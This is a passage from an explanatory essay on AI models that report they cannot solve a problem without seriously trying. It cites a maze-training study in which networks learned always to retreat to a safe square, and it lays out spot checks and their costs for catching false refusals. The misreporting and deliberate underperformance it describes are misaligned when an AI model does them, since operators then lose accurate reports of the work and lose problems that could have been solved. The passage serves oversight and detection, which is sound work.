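A failed attempt can still be valuable to the right person. One of the DeepMind system's workstreams produced a proof in which a reviewing agent found a flaw. The mathematician M. Lackenby saw a clever strategy in the proof and learned from the objection where it failed. He then filled the gap and settled an open problem in group theory.

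### "I cannot" or "I did not try"

A model can report that it couldn't solve a problem without having seriously tried, and the report may look the same as one that follows a serious attempt. Training can cause this by accident. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, walking to a nearby safe square earned 0.4, and failing earned 0. Every maze had a solution, but with two common training methods the network soon went to the safe square every time, so its retreats didn't indicate which mazes were hard. Their own method avoids this by keeping up the pressure to succeed even when successes become rare.

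The cheapest check is to compare the model's report with its log. A model that claims to have tried three methods but used 200 tokens probably didn't try very hard. For stronger evidence, an operator can pick declined problems at random and have a system attempt them:

| Spot check | What a success shows |
|---|---|
| Same model and budget, with an answer required | The model could have solved the problem as given |
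| Same model, larger budget | More budget helps, or the original budget was enough if the run stayed within it |
| Another system | The problem is solvable, but perhaps not by the first model |

Che and colleagues used the first kind of check to show that their collapsed model could still answer the questions it was declining. But one success is weak evidence that a model was wrong to decline. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem will succeed in one check out of five, and declining may still have been the right decision. A failed check is also inconclusive, because a model that didn't try the first time may not try the second time either. Using another system for the check helps when the model may not be trying.

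Suppose 10% of a model's refusals are false, and a check exposes a false one 60% of the time. Each random check then has a 6% chance of finding a false refusal, and 49 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Ganz and colleagues report an average cost of $0.72 for Opus 4.7 working alone. At that price, the 49 checks would cost about $35, or 3.5 cents per refusal if the model has declined 1,000 problems. If a person did the checks at $5 each, they would cost $245.

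The actual cost would probably be higher, because declined problems tend to be harder than average and someone has to verify the answers. Tests can verify software repairs, but checking a long proof may take an expert longer than the model took to write it. An operator can limit the cost by first making the model attempt the declined problems at the original budget, then trying larger budgets and other systems on a sample of those still unsolved.
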